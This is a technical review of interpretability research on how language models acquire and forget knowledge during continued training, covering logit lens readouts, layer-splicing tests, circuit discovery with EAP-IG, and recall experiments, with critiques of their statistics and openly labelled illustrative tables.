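Relative changes look larger in layers that start low, and this distortion is far greater for probabilities near zero than for attribute rates. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.0002 is a 100% increase, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 is only a 20% increase, even though it is 200 times larger in absolute terms.

The paper also calculates its percentages in two ways. In the part with the forgetting claim, it divides the difference by the value for the target model, meaning the adapted model in the comparison. In the part with the 3,000 prompts, it divides by the value for the base model. The choice makes a large difference:

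| Base value → adapted value | Absolute change | Divided by base value | Divided by adapted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 → 0.0002 | +0.0001 | +100% | +50% |
| 0.10 → 0.12 | +0.02 | +20% | +17% |
| 0.01 → 0.10 | +0.09 | +900% | +90% |
| 0.10 → 0.01 | −0.09 | −90% | −900% |

Dividing by the adapted value keeps every gain below 100% but puts no limit on losses, and dividing by the base value does the reverse. The last two rows describe changes of equal size in opposite directions, yet either can look ten times as large as the other, depending on the denominator. The percentages from the two parts of the paper therefore aren't directly comparable, and the method used for the forgetting claim makes losses look large.

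Forgetting should be measured from the model that had just finished its AI training, not from the base model. If a target's rank goes from 2,400 in the base model to 90 after AI training and then to 300 after culture text, the final model still looks much better than the base, even though it has forgotten something since its AI training.

### Why a loss can grow with depth by itself

A difference that enters the residual stream at layer 20 carries through to layer 40 unless something cancels it, and the readout can make it appear to grow. In the invented example below, culture training has halved the odds, $p/(1-p)$, of the correct word at layer 20. Layers 21 to 40 then multiply the odds by 500 in both models.

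| | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after AI training | 0.0010 | 0.333 |
| Probability after AI, then culture | 0.0005 | 0.200 |
| Absolute loss | 0.0005 | 0.133 |
| Loss as a share of the first row | 50% | 40% |
| Difference in the logarithm of the odds | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With no further damage in layers 21 to 40, the absolute loss grows more than 250-fold, the percentage loss shrinks, and the difference in log-odds stays the same. In a real model, the final normalisation and the later layers' responses to their changed input would also affect these measures.

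Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, gives an exact way to separate these effects. Let $F_\ell$ be layer $\ell$ before further training and $F'_\ell$ the same layer afterwards. Let $h^{(\ell-1)}$ be the old states entering the layer and $E_{\ell-1}$ the amount by which training has changed them. The change leaving the layer is

$$E_\ell = \underbrace{F'_\ell\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big) - F_\ell\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big)}_{\text{created at layer } \ell} + \underbrace{F'_\ell\big(h^{(\ell-1)} + E_{\ell-1}\big) - F'_\ell\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big)}_{\text{carried from below}}$$

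The two parts can reinforce or cancel each other. Wu points out that the difference between neighbouring points on a layer curve therefore does not measure that layer's causal contribution.

In one of Wu's own experiments, a 48-layer model had a large table of stored vectors for short token sequences, which fed into the second layer. Wu froze all the transformer's own weights and trained only the table on seven tasks in turn. Later layers could only pass on changes that came from the table, but the model's hidden states on general mathematics text still shifted by 26%. A plot by depth would show changes in dozens of layers whose weights had stayed the same.

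### Joining the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another

A better test would run a prompt through layers 1 to 24 of the culture-trained model, then pass the states at every position through layers 25 to 48 and the readout of the AI model. For example, the target's rank might be 3 in the AI model and 40 after culture training. If the joined model also gives 40, the damage was already in the states at layer 24. If it gives 3, the damage came from the upper layers or the readout. The reverse combination, with the AI model's lower layers and the culture-trained model's upper layers and readout, would check the result. Repeating both tests with the split at each layer would show where the damage arises.

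*TULIP* (2026), a study of removing facts from models, did something similar. It inserted hidden states from a model that had learned certain facts into one that had never trained on them. Past a certain layer, the second model produced the answers as well as the first. By that layer, the hidden states already contained the facts, and the remaining layers could produce the answers without having been trained on them. This layer varied widely between inputs. An average over 3,000 prompts could hide such variation, because losses that appear abruptly at different layers average out to a smooth rise with depth.

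*TULIP* also explains why the receiving model matters. If that model already encodes the fact, its upper layers may produce the answer without the inserted state, so a correct answer doesn't show that the inserted state contained the fact. The AI model's upper layers could produce "backpropagation" this way. The base GPT-2 XL would be a useful second receiver, especially on prompts that it gets wrong and the AI model gets right.

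A failure is also ambiguous, because the two halves may simply be incompatible. One could measure how much the joining itself lowers performance by training a second model on the same AI papers in a different order, then joining its lower layers to the first model's upper ones.

The readout needs a separate check. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) locates forgetting in the output embeddings of tokens that are rare or absent in the new text. These tokens receive only tiny gradients, but Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides gradients by their typical size and so still takes full steps. "Backpropagation" rarely appears in text on culture, so its output vector could drift in this way. That alone could lower the word's logit lens score at every layer, and decoding the culture-trained model's states with the AI model's readout would reveal it. But editing the drifted vectors after training reversed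 less than 5% of the forgetting, so the damage seems to extend beyond them.

A loss in the middle layers could also be partly a uniform shift in the hidden states. In the small model that *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) analyses, training on new facts moved the hidden states for old facts in a common direction. Restoring their average brought back some of the recall, though less and less as training went on. The same test on GPT-2 would take little compute. It would subtract the average change at layer 20, measured over many prompts, and then run the remaining layers to show whether any of the lost knowledge comes back and so had not been erased.

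### Later measurements of drift

*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Imanov, 2026) appears to offer strong support for the claim that forgetting starts in the middle layers. It compares hidden states before and after fine-tuning with CKA, a similarity score between 0 and 1. The score fell by 0.32–0.47 in the middle layers, 0.15–0.23 in the lower layers and 0.08–0.14 in the upper layers.

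These numbers are very weak evidence. The paper reports internal measurements across six models that include GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose developers don't give outside researchers access to their hidden states. It reports the worst forgetting when successive tasks were least similar, but also states that greater similarity went with worse forgetting. It also describes a fall in accuracy from 89.3% to 67.2% as 24.8 points, when it is 22.1. A mid-2026 revision limits the internal analysis to open-weight models and again puts the peak in the middle layers, but given these problems, the result needs independent confirmation.

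Even if the figures are right, they fit only half of the claim about GPT-2, because the upper layers changed least. Wu also notes that CKA ignores uniform scaling and rotation of the hidden states, both of which change the scores from a fixed unembedding.

Other evidence on location is mixed. Wu cites earlier work by Ramasesh and colleagues that placed forgetting in the higher layers. In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) restored old weights in a language-adapted model and found that the middle layers mattered most for reading comprehension but not for translation. There may be no single layer range where forgetting starts.

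Wu's results also show that the choice of prompts matters. Forgetting of a task correlated with drift on that task's own inputs, measured from the checkpoint that had just learned it (0.85 in the main model and 0.71 in Llama-3-8B). Drift on general text predicted forgetting poorly. Training only the table caused much less drift on general text than LoRA did, but it caused about as much drift on earlier tasks' inputs as a single shared LoRA, and about as much loss of performance on those tasks.

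Direction matters as well as size. If the unembedding is fixed, the lead of the correct token $y$ over a competitor $c$ changes by exactly

$$(w_y - w_c)\cdot e$$

where $w_y$ and $w_c$ are the two tokens' output vectors and $e$ is the change in the final hidden state after normalisation. A large drift at right angles to $w_y - w_c$ leaves their order alone, while a small one directly against it can be enough to lose the word.

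Sharma and colleagues' models could also be used to compare the changes made by successive stages of training. At each layer, subtracting the base model's state from the AI model's gives the change from AI training, and subtracting the AI model's state from the final model's gives the change from culture training. Culture training partly undid the earlier change if the two point in opposite directions, and moved the states in a new direction if they are at right angles. Wu found much cancellation of this kind between successive tasks. With table-only training, the squared drift over the whole sequence was 15% of the sum of the squared changes at each step, compared with 40–56% for the two LoRA methods.

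## Following newly learned facts through training with circuits and readouts

When GPT-2 XL ranks "backpropagation" higher after training on AI papers, it's hard to say how much of the change is new knowledge, because the base model's training data probably already covered neural networks. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing facts. If they make up a person called Liora Shane Driscoll and decide that she works at Google, a model that later names her employer reliably must have learned it from the new text. The researchers also know how often each fact occurred in the corpus, and in what words.

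A model can still guess some answers correctly. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on invented biographies and compared them with an ideal guesser that uses only how common each answer is. Suppose the biographies mention 100 companies equally often. The guesser gives each a probability of 1%, so its loss on company names is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, and the right company is among its top ten in 10% of cases. Only a better score than this shows that a model has learned about particular people.

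### Finding a circuit

A readout shows where an answer becomes decodable, but not which parts of the network produce it. Circuit discovery looks for those parts by treating the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Each node's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so an edge runs from every node to every later one. Activation patching could test these edges one at a time, but GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of them, and each test requires another run of the model.

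Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches at once. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, developed a more reliable variant called EAP-IG. For the fact about Google, it works like this:

1. Take a clean prompt, "Liora Shane Driscoll works for the company of", and a corrupted prompt that names someone else, who works at Boeing, say. Measure performance as the logit of "Google" minus the logit of "Boeing".
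2. Run both prompts and record every component's output.
3. Blend the input vectors of the two prompts in five steps. At each step, compute how sensitive the performance is to the input of every component.
4. Score the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ by multiplying the difference in $u$'s output between the two prompts by the average sensitivity at $v$.
5. Keep the edges with the largest scores, ignoring sign. Replace the signals on all other edges with those from the corrupted prompt, and check how much of the performance survives.

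In symbols, with $x$ and $x'$ for the clean and corrupted input vectors, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ for the outputs of $u$, and $L$ for the negative of the performance, the score is

$$S(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\nabla_v L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{5}(x - x')\Big)$$

The older method used only the gradient on the clean prompt, which can be nearly zero even where a patch would change the answer, because a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the older scores with real patching on one task and found only a weak relationship ($R^2 = 0.27$). Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than the older method's on many of their tasks, though real patching sometimes did better than both.

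Studies of newly learned facts usually keep enough edges in the circuit to preserve 70% of the model's performance. On Hanna and colleagues' scale, 100% is the full model's score on the clean prompt and 0% is its score on the corrupted one. If "Google" leads "Boeing" by 5 on the clean prompt and trails by 5 on the corrupted one, a circuit in which "Google" leads by 2 recovers 7 of the 10 points, or 70%.

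### Circuits for fictional people

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, invented biographies for 50,000 people, each with a birth date, city, university, major and company. A script inserted these details into sentence templates, chosen from 50 per relation, to produce text such as "Liora Shane Driscoll is a worker at Google." Each person appears between 1 and 27 times in the corpus, which totals 10 million tokens. The corpus mixes fictional people with real celebrities at a ratio of four to one, but the celebrities' attributes are also invented.

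Ou and colleagues continued pretraining four models on this corpus and extracted circuits for city, major and company at successive checkpoints. All four models learned facts about celebrities faster than facts about wholly fictional people. Ou and colleagues conclude that models integrate new knowledge more easily when it relates to what they already know. That's plausible, but the difference could also come from the names. The fictional names combine first, middle and last names from shared lists, so they are harder to tell apart than celebrities' names. Fictional people with equally distinctive names would be a useful control.

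Frequent facts also did better than rare ones. But on frequent facts, circuits found with rare facts worked about as well as those found with frequent facts. The model therefore seems to use much the same mechanism for both, and it fails on rare facts because it has learned too little about the people involved.

To track the circuits' structure, the researchers converted the edge scores into shares $P(e)$ that sum to one and calculated their entropy:

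$$H = -\sum_e P(e)\log P(e)$$

Entropy is high when many edges matter equally and low when a few dominate. It is 1.39 for four equally important edges, and 0.17 when one edge has 97% of the importance and the other three have 1% each. Entropy fell throughout training in all four models, but at some point it began to fall more slowly, earlier in the larger models.

| Model | Edges in the model | Edges kept | Share kept | Epoch when change slowed |
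|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,491 | 8,000 | 25% | 7 of 25 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 231,877 | 20,000 | 9% | 4 of 15 |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 742,996 | 50,000 | 7% | 1 of 10 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) | 886,597 | 50,000 | 6% | 1 of 7 |

Ou and colleagues call the period before the slowdown "formation" and the period after it "optimization". The circuits' overlap with the final checkpoint's circuit also rose more slowly after the same points.

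Neither curve is strong evidence for two distinct phases. A single, unchanging process that covers half the remaining distance in each epoch would also look fast at first and slow later. Overlap with the final circuit must reach 100% at the final checkpoint, so some rise is guaranteed. For TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, the slowdown comes at epoch 1, which leaves very little of a first phase to observe.

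A better test held the circuit's structure fixed by taking the list of edges from one checkpoint of GPT-2 Small and applying it to all the others, using each checkpoint's own weights. The researchers did this with four edge lists, taken from the start of training, just before the slowdown, just after it, and the end of training. All of the resulting circuits improved only after the slowdown. By the end, circuits using the two later edge lists did 54% better on average than those using the two earlier ones, measured by how often the answer's first token was in the top ten.

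The later structure helps, but even the base model's structure supports some recall once the weights have changed. The 54% also overstates the change at the slowdown, because it includes the structure from the final checkpoint, which the method selected to suit the final weights, and the one from the start, which predates any learning. Comparing only the structures from just before and just after epoch 7 would isolate the change.

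### How repeatable the circuits are

A change in the circuit between checkpoints is hard to interpret unless the method finds nearly the same circuit when it is rerun on one checkpoint. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B by resampling the prompts and varying the settings. Small changes produced very different circuits, including with EAP-IG. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence templates for one task activate distinct circuits, which matters here because Ou and colleagues queried each relation with a single template.

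Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also found that circuits were not very specific to their tasks. They tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and measured the overlap between two circuits as shared components divided by all components in either circuit. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, while circuits for the same task from EAP-IG and another attribution method overlapped by only 0.23. Removing another task's EAP-IG circuit hurt a task almost as much as removing its own, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points. A circuit for "works for the company of" may therefore consist largely of components the model needs for almost everything.

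Ou and colleagues' circuits are also large. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of GPT-2 Small's edges that recover at least 85% of performance, while Ou and colleagues kept 25% of the edges, about 8,000, for a target of 70%. When Ou and colleagues trained the adapted GPT-2 Small on a second set of biographies, more than 60% of the edges in its circuits changed. If that means at most 3,200 of the original 8,000 remained, the overlap was not far above the roughly 1,970 edges that two random sets of that size would share. Extracting the circuit several times at one checkpoint, with different prompts each time, would show how much of this turnover is noise. The same check would help interpret the rapid turnover that *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports for real documents.

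### The answer becomes readable before the last layer

Ou and colleagues also decoded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt after every layer, and tracked the first token of the correct answer across checkpoints. Before the slowdown, that token ranked far from first and had a low probability, even in the middle and deeper layers. After the slowdown, it was already prominent in the middle-to-later layers, before the final layer. They call this "early decoding", where "early" refers to depth in the network rather than time in training.

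The numbers below are invented to illustrate the pattern. They give the rank of the target "Google" in a model with 12 layers, like GPT-2 Small, and circuits that settle around epoch 7.

| | Base model | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 9,000 | 8,800 | 7,900 | 7,100 |
| Layer 8 | 5,200 | 4,100 | 240 | 4 |
| Layer 12 (last) | 800 | 120 | 6 | 1 |

At epoch 25, "Google" is already near the top of the model's predictions by layer 8, and the remaining layers only move it up a few places. At epoch 5, layer 8 shows almost no sign of it. Ou and colleagues attribute the difference to attention heads in the middle and deeper layers, which can extract the answer by epoch 25 but not at epoch 5.

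Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) give a real example in *LensLapse*, a tool that displays logit lens readouts across public checkpoints. They prompted the six-layer Pythia-70M with "The capital of Japan is the city of". "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000 of 143,000, but only at the last layer; layer 5 still decoded to "Japan". By the end of training, "Tokyo" was the top prediction at both layers. This is the same movement towards earlier layers, though in ordinary pretraining and for one fact.

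"Tokyo" lost first place for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000, and ranked first at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints that Okada and colleagues examined. A study with only a handful of checkpoints could easily be off by tens of thousands of steps about when the model learned the fact. Averaging over many facts would also hide these reversals.

Early decoding doesn't necessarily mean that the model retrieves the fact about Liora at layer 8. Training on thousands of sentences about employers makes every company in the corpus a likelier answer to this prompt, so "Google" could climb at layer 8 whatever name comes first. A more specific measure subtracts the average logit of the other companies:

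$$s_\ell = u^{(\ell)}_{\text{Google}} - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} u^{(\ell)}_{c}$$

Here $u^{(\ell)}$ are the logits decoded after layer $\ell$, and $C$ is the set of other companies. A general preference for company names largely cancels out. Averaging $s_\ell$ over people with different employers would control for any special preference for Google.

Changes in the readout could also contribute, because training adjusts GPT-2's unembedding along with its layers. Ou and colleagues don't mention the final normalisation in their description.

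Early decoding and the slowdown occur at about the same time, which suggests they are related, but many things improve during training and often change together. The best evidence would be that the timing of early decoding shifts with that of the slowdown from model to model. Ou and colleagues plot readouts for GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and TinyLlama, whose slowdowns came at epochs 7, 4 and 1, so only the two GPT-2 models have much training before the slowdown to compare.

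### Deep-to-shallow learning

According to Geva and colleagues, a model recalls a fact when lower layers enrich the subject with related information and attention in higher layers then extracts the answer. Ou and colleagues conclude that these abilities develop in the opposite order during training, a pattern they call "deep-to-shallow". The middle and deeper layers first learn to extract, and the lower layers later enrich their representations of the new people.

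The two orders don't conflict, because one describes a single forward pass and the other describes training. The percentages below are invented, and show how well each group of layers performs its function compared with how well it does so at the end of training.

| | Base model | Epoch 7 | Epoch 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 7–12: extract the answer from the person's hidden state | 10% | 90% | 100% |
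| Layers 1–6: add facts to the person's hidden state | 5% | 30% | 100% |

Within each column, computation runs from the lower row to the upper row, since layer 7 can't run before layer 6. Across the columns, the upper row nears its final value by epoch 7, and the lower row does so only later. At epoch 7, the model can look up facts about Liora well but has stored few of them, so it still answers badly.

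Zucchet and colleagues offer an explanation for why a model could learn to extract facts before it has stored any. When the model wrongly predicts Liora's employer, the correction has to reach the positions of her name, where the missing fact belongs. It travels back along the same attention connections that carry information forward. Until the prediction position attends to the name, most of the correction goes to the wrong words, and the model stores facts slowly.

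To test this idea, they saved one model's attention patterns at several points in training, then trained a new model from scratch with those patterns in place of its own. In ordinary training, their models spent a long time doing no better than the guesser before they began to learn about individuals. A new model given attention patterns from after this plateau skipped it. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, because they focused on the words that identify the type of fact rather than the name. This is good evidence that useful attention speeds up the storage of facts, at least in an 8-layer model trained on no other text.

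Ou and colleagues' own evidence is less direct. They classified attention heads by how much of each head's effect on the output came from the subject and how much came from the relation words. In the two GPT-2 models, "mover heads", which rely on the subject, rose from almost none before the slowdown, while "relation heads" declined. Both changes occurred mainly in the middle and deeper layers. In the same period, the circuits gained edges that start in those layers and lost edges that start in lower ones.

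Both measures could be misleading. A head counts as a mover head only if what it takes from the name affects the output. If Liora's hidden state contains nothing about her employer, even a head that could extract this information would have little to pass on. The rise in mover heads could therefore come from richer hidden states in the lower layers, which would reverse the conclusion about which came first. The lower layers also lose edges partly because each GPT-2 Small circuit has a fixed total of 8,000, so any gain in one place requires a loss elsewhere.

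They also did not measure the later enrichment of the lower layers directly, but inferred it because recall kept improving after the circuits' structure had settled. Their layer readouts used the last token of the prompt, whereas enrichment happens at the person's name. A more direct test would copy the hidden state at "Driscoll" from the epoch 25 model into the epoch 7 model and run the remaining layers. If the epoch 7 model then answered "Google", its upper layers could already extract the fact and had lacked only the information. If it failed, either its upper layers could not yet extract the fact or the two checkpoints' hidden states had incompatible formats. Repeating the test with facts that the epoch 7 model already knew would help distinguish these explanations.

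The pattern may also apply only when a model has to learn a new kind of lookup. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a model that could already recall facts about one set of people on a new set, its attention patterns barely changed. Performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps. A small experiment without any attention layers reproduced this collapse, which suggests that changes in the MLPs caused it. A model that can already look up the side effects of familiar drugs might only need to store facts about new ones.

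The lookup would be harder to learn from real domain text than from the biographies. In Ou and colleagues' sample biography, every sentence starts with the person's full name and ends with the answer. A medical paper might name a drug once, call it "the compound" after that, and report its side effects in a table. The four models have at most 1.3 billion parameters, and larger models might already have extraction routes that work for new subjects.

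### Invented concepts

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, studied general knowledge instead of facts about individuals. They took 1,000 real concepts, such as "dog", from a database of everyday knowledge and gave each an invented name. They trained models on facts about the renamed concepts, such as that a dog can run, and then tested whether the models could complete the same facts in new wording.

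This guarantees novelty less strongly than random biographies do. A model that reads that something has fur and chases cats could recognise a dog under another name and fill in other facts about dogs from memory. Yao and colleagues kept only one answer for each concept and relation, partly so that the concepts would not just be real ones with new names, but the remaining facts still fit together as they do in the real world.

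They measured how much the correct answer's logit rose during training on the concepts and how much it fell during later training on fictional biographies. They then extracted one circuit per concept and described its shape. Density is the share of possible edges that are present, and core depth (the average k-core) reflects how tightly connected the middle of the circuit is. Hub concentration measures how unevenly influence is spread across the nodes, and global efficiency is higher when paths between nodes are shorter. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with learning and then with forgetting.

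| Circuit measure | GPT-2 Large | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.33 / 0.42 |
| Core depth | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.32 / 0.41 |
| Hub concentration | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.33 / 0.39 |
| Global efficiency | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.33 / 0.37 | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.29 / 0.30 |

In GPT-2 Large, the correlations are between 0.41 and 0.46, compared with between −0.08 and 0.08 for random structures. Circuit shape is therefore only moderately related to learning, since a correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20% of the variation in rank.

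Concepts that the model learned more strongly also tended to lose more later. Yao and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between strong learning and stability. But if $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are a concept's scores in the base model, after learning and after the later training, then learning is $s_1 - s_0$ and forgetting is $s_1 - s_2$, so an unusually high $s_1$ raises both. Even if the three scores were uncorrelated and had equal variance, learning and forgetting would have a correlation of 0.5. The shared $s_1$ could also explain why each circuit measure correlates about equally with learning and forgetting, since any measure that tracks $s_1$ would do so.

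The most practical result is that replaying concepts with dense circuits reduced forgetting more than replaying random ones. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on recent real-world facts and then on biographies, with a few of the earlier examples mixed back in. When they replayed the 1% of concepts with the densest circuits, the model kept 22.5% accuracy on the earlier facts, compared with 11.8% for a random 1% and 1.9% for no replay. At a replay rate of 10%, accuracy was 69.2% with the densest circuits and 60.9% with a random selection.

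Density is therefore useful for choosing what to replay, though not necessarily because dense circuits are fragile. Density may instead be highest for the concepts the model has learned best, which it can therefore forget the most. Replaying the facts with the highest $s_1$ would test this and take much less compute than extracting a circuit for every concept.

Yao and colleagues also found that similar concepts interfere with each other. GPT-2 Large gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.58 when it learned a concept alongside the 100 most similar ones, and 0.76 alongside the 100 least similar. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main effect was slower learning. Text from a single field contains many closely related concepts, so domain-adaptive pretraining probably involves a lot of this interference.

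### Changing roles during ordinary pretraining

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed real facts through the original pretraining of OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers. They examined 40 checkpoints from the first 200,000 steps, plus the final model. Instead of EAP-IG, they used a cheaper method that traces each output back through the network and keeps the components whose contributions exceed a threshold. They then sorted the components by what they contribute to:

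- general components help to predict all kinds of tokens in the test sentences
- entity components contribute mainly to subjects and answers
- relation-answer components contribute to the answers for one relation, such as capital cities
- answer-specific components contribute to the answer for a single fact

At the first checkpoint, 113 of the 1,024 attention heads were active, and 94 of those were general. In the final model, 423 were active, including 233 general, 78 relation-answer and 99 answer-specific heads. The model thus began with mostly general heads and added more specialised ones later. From one checkpoint to the next, a general head had a 95% chance of keeping its role, while an answer-specific head had a 48% chance of doing so and a 29% chance of becoming inactive.

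Hakimi and colleagues also report an overlap of only 0.2 between the answer-specific heads in the final model and those in the previous checkpoint they sampled. That checkpoint is from step 200,000 and training ended at step 651,581, with about 70% of the training tokens in between, so the low overlap doesn't show rapid turnover. The 48% figure is better evidence of instability because it mostly describes checkpoints 5,000 steps apart. Even so, a head whose contribution stays near the threshold could change category repeatedly without its behavior changing much.

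The MLPs looked much steadier, and most remained general throughout. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because they analyzed each MLP as a single unit. OLMo-7B has only one MLP per layer, each with thousands of neurons, so the neurons involved in recalling a fact could change while the MLP kept its label. If new facts are stored mainly in MLP weights, this method could miss much of the change.

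The results don't show a deep-to-shallow order. Heads in the early and late layers changed roles often, while those in layers 10 to 18 were comparatively stable. This doesn't directly contradict Ou and colleagues, who studied how models that could already use language learned new facts. OLMo-7B was learning language and facts together. By the first checkpoint studied, it had already seen 20 billion tokens, 2,000 times as many as the corpus of fictional biographies contains, so any brief phase in which extraction developed first could have ended before the measurements began.

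## What the model can recall at each stage of training

A layer readout can improve before the model gives the right answer. If further training moves "backpropagation" from rank 40 to rank 5 at the last layer, some other word still ranks first. Even a word that does rank first may do so only after a prompt worded like the training text. Layer readouts from successive checkpoints therefore need to be paired with a test of the model's answers. Such a test is also imperfect, because a model can answer wrongly for reasons that have little to do with the knowledge it has stored. Much of the disagreement about forgetting is over whether wrong answers show that knowledge has been lost.

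### Ten questions after every epoch

In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi trained three instruction-tuned models on updated Wikipedia pages and questioned them after every epoch (one pass through the corpus). They chose 100 people and places from Dolma, the open corpus used to pretrain OLMo. For each, they took its main page and the 99 pages that mention it most, then replaced these with newer revisions, which gave 9,171 different documents. OLMo had already been trained on older versions of these pages, so the new facts appeared in a familiar style and setting.

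Each person or place had ten short-answer questions based on its main page. The recall score is the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. The table gives the results for plain LoRA training at the even-numbered epochs.

| Model | Recall before training | Epoch 2 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 6 | Epoch 8 | Epoch 10 | Perplexity, epoch 2 → 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
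| OLMo 7B | 41% | 45% | 41% | 39% | 38% | 35% | 8.28 → 7.65 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 30% | 35% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 11.66 → 10.30 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 52% | 52% | 48% | 51% | 51% | 51% | 7.16 → 5.56 |

Perplexity fell steadily in all three models, but recall followed a different pattern in each. It rose and then fell in OLMo, rose and then levelled off in the small LLaMA, and never improved in the large LLaMA, whose perplexity fell the most. OLMo's checkpoint with the lowest perplexity had its worst recall.

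Mousavi and colleagues describe this as a cycle of acquisition and forgetting. They count an entity as acquired when its average score reaches 60% and as forgotten when it drops below that. In the last epoch of the small LLaMA's run, one entity was acquired and five were forgotten, although average recall had been steady. Some of these changes are probably real, but a changed answer to one question out of ten can shift an entity's score by 10 points, so entities near 60% will cross that threshold often.

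The threshold also affects the paper's conclusion that models mainly learn about entities that were frequent in the original pretraining data. In the small LLaMA, recall had risen by epoch 10 by 10 points for frequent entities and 9 points for less frequent ones. Because the frequent entities started at 38% and the others at 22%, a similar gain put more of the frequent entities above the 60% threshold. The less frequent group includes Rafael Nadal and Michelle Obama, so the experiment provides little evidence about obscure subjects.

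Two of the alternative training methods added a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model. When that version was the previous epoch's model, OLMo reached 49% at epoch 2 but fell back to 42% by epoch 10. When it was the original model, OLMo kept almost all of its other skills but learned almost nothing, scoring 43% at epoch 10.

The questions cover both old and new facts. The models could answer many of the questions before training, and only one of the five question types asks about facts likely to have changed, such as a person's current job. OLMo fell from 41% to 35%, so it must have lost the ability to answer some questions that it could answer at the start.

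### A hundred epochs, and a comparison with looking things up

Mousavi and colleagues trained the small LLaMA for 100 epochs on only the 100 main pages to find out whether the models just needed more training. Recall peaked at 37–38% in epochs 3 to 5, then fell to 20–23%, below its level of 30% before training. Perplexity fell quickly and stayed low.

The model may have lost the ability to answer questions rather than the facts themselves. Its average accuracy on two multiple-choice tests fell from 50% to below 30% within ten epochs. Guessing would score about 29% on average, since one test has four options and the other has three. In one of the ten-epoch runs, the model scored only 21% on the three-option test, where guessing would score about 33%. Lost knowledge alone would not normally push a score below chance, but answers in the wrong format could.

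This explanation is plausible because the models began as instruction-following assistants, were then trained on plain documents without the chat format, and were tested with instruction-style questions. Giving each checkpoint a few worked examples, or an unfinished sentence to complete, would help to show whether it lacks the fact or fails to answer properly.

Mousavi and colleagues also tested retrieval, in which a search step finds a relevant document and adds it to the prompt. The table shows the average of their scores for the frequent and less frequent entities.

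| Model | No training | Best trained checkpoint | Retrieval from all documents | Correct document supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 41% | 49% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 30% | 41.5% | 50% | 60% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 52% | 55% | 59% | 68.5% |

Retrieval did better on average than the best checkpoint, even though the researchers chose that checkpoint using the same questions, which favours training. The exception is the number of entities on which OLMo scored above 60%, which was 33 for the best checkpoint and 25 with retrieval from all documents. The models scored only 60–69% even with the correct document in the prompt, so that range is a fairer ceiling for the trained models than 100%. Training took the small LLaMA a little over a third of the way from its starting score to that ceiling.

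### Moving away from the first circuit

Mousavi and colleagues also used EAP-IG, the circuit analysis method that Ou and colleagues applied to invented biographies, to extract a circuit of 50,000 edges from the small LLaMA after each epoch. They compared each circuit with the one from before training, and report that training replaced most of the original edges in the first epoch and that the overlap kept falling afterward. In their view, this constant rebuilding explains why the model doesn't retain facts.

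This seems to conflict with Ou and colleagues' finding that circuits gradually converge. But Ou and colleagues measured similarity to the last circuit, and Mousavi and colleagues measured similarity to the first. A model that moves steadily from one circuit to another will become less like the first and more like the last. Comparing each circuit with the one just before it would show whether the changes are slowing down. The two models in this invented example look the same when compared with the original circuit:

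| Similarity | Epoch 1 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 7 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the original circuit, both models | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| To the previous epoch's circuit, model that settles | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| To the previous epoch's circuit, model that keeps changing | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The similarity score can also make circuits look more different than they are. It divides the number of shared edges by the number of distinct edges across both circuits, so two circuits of equal size that share half their edges score 0.33.

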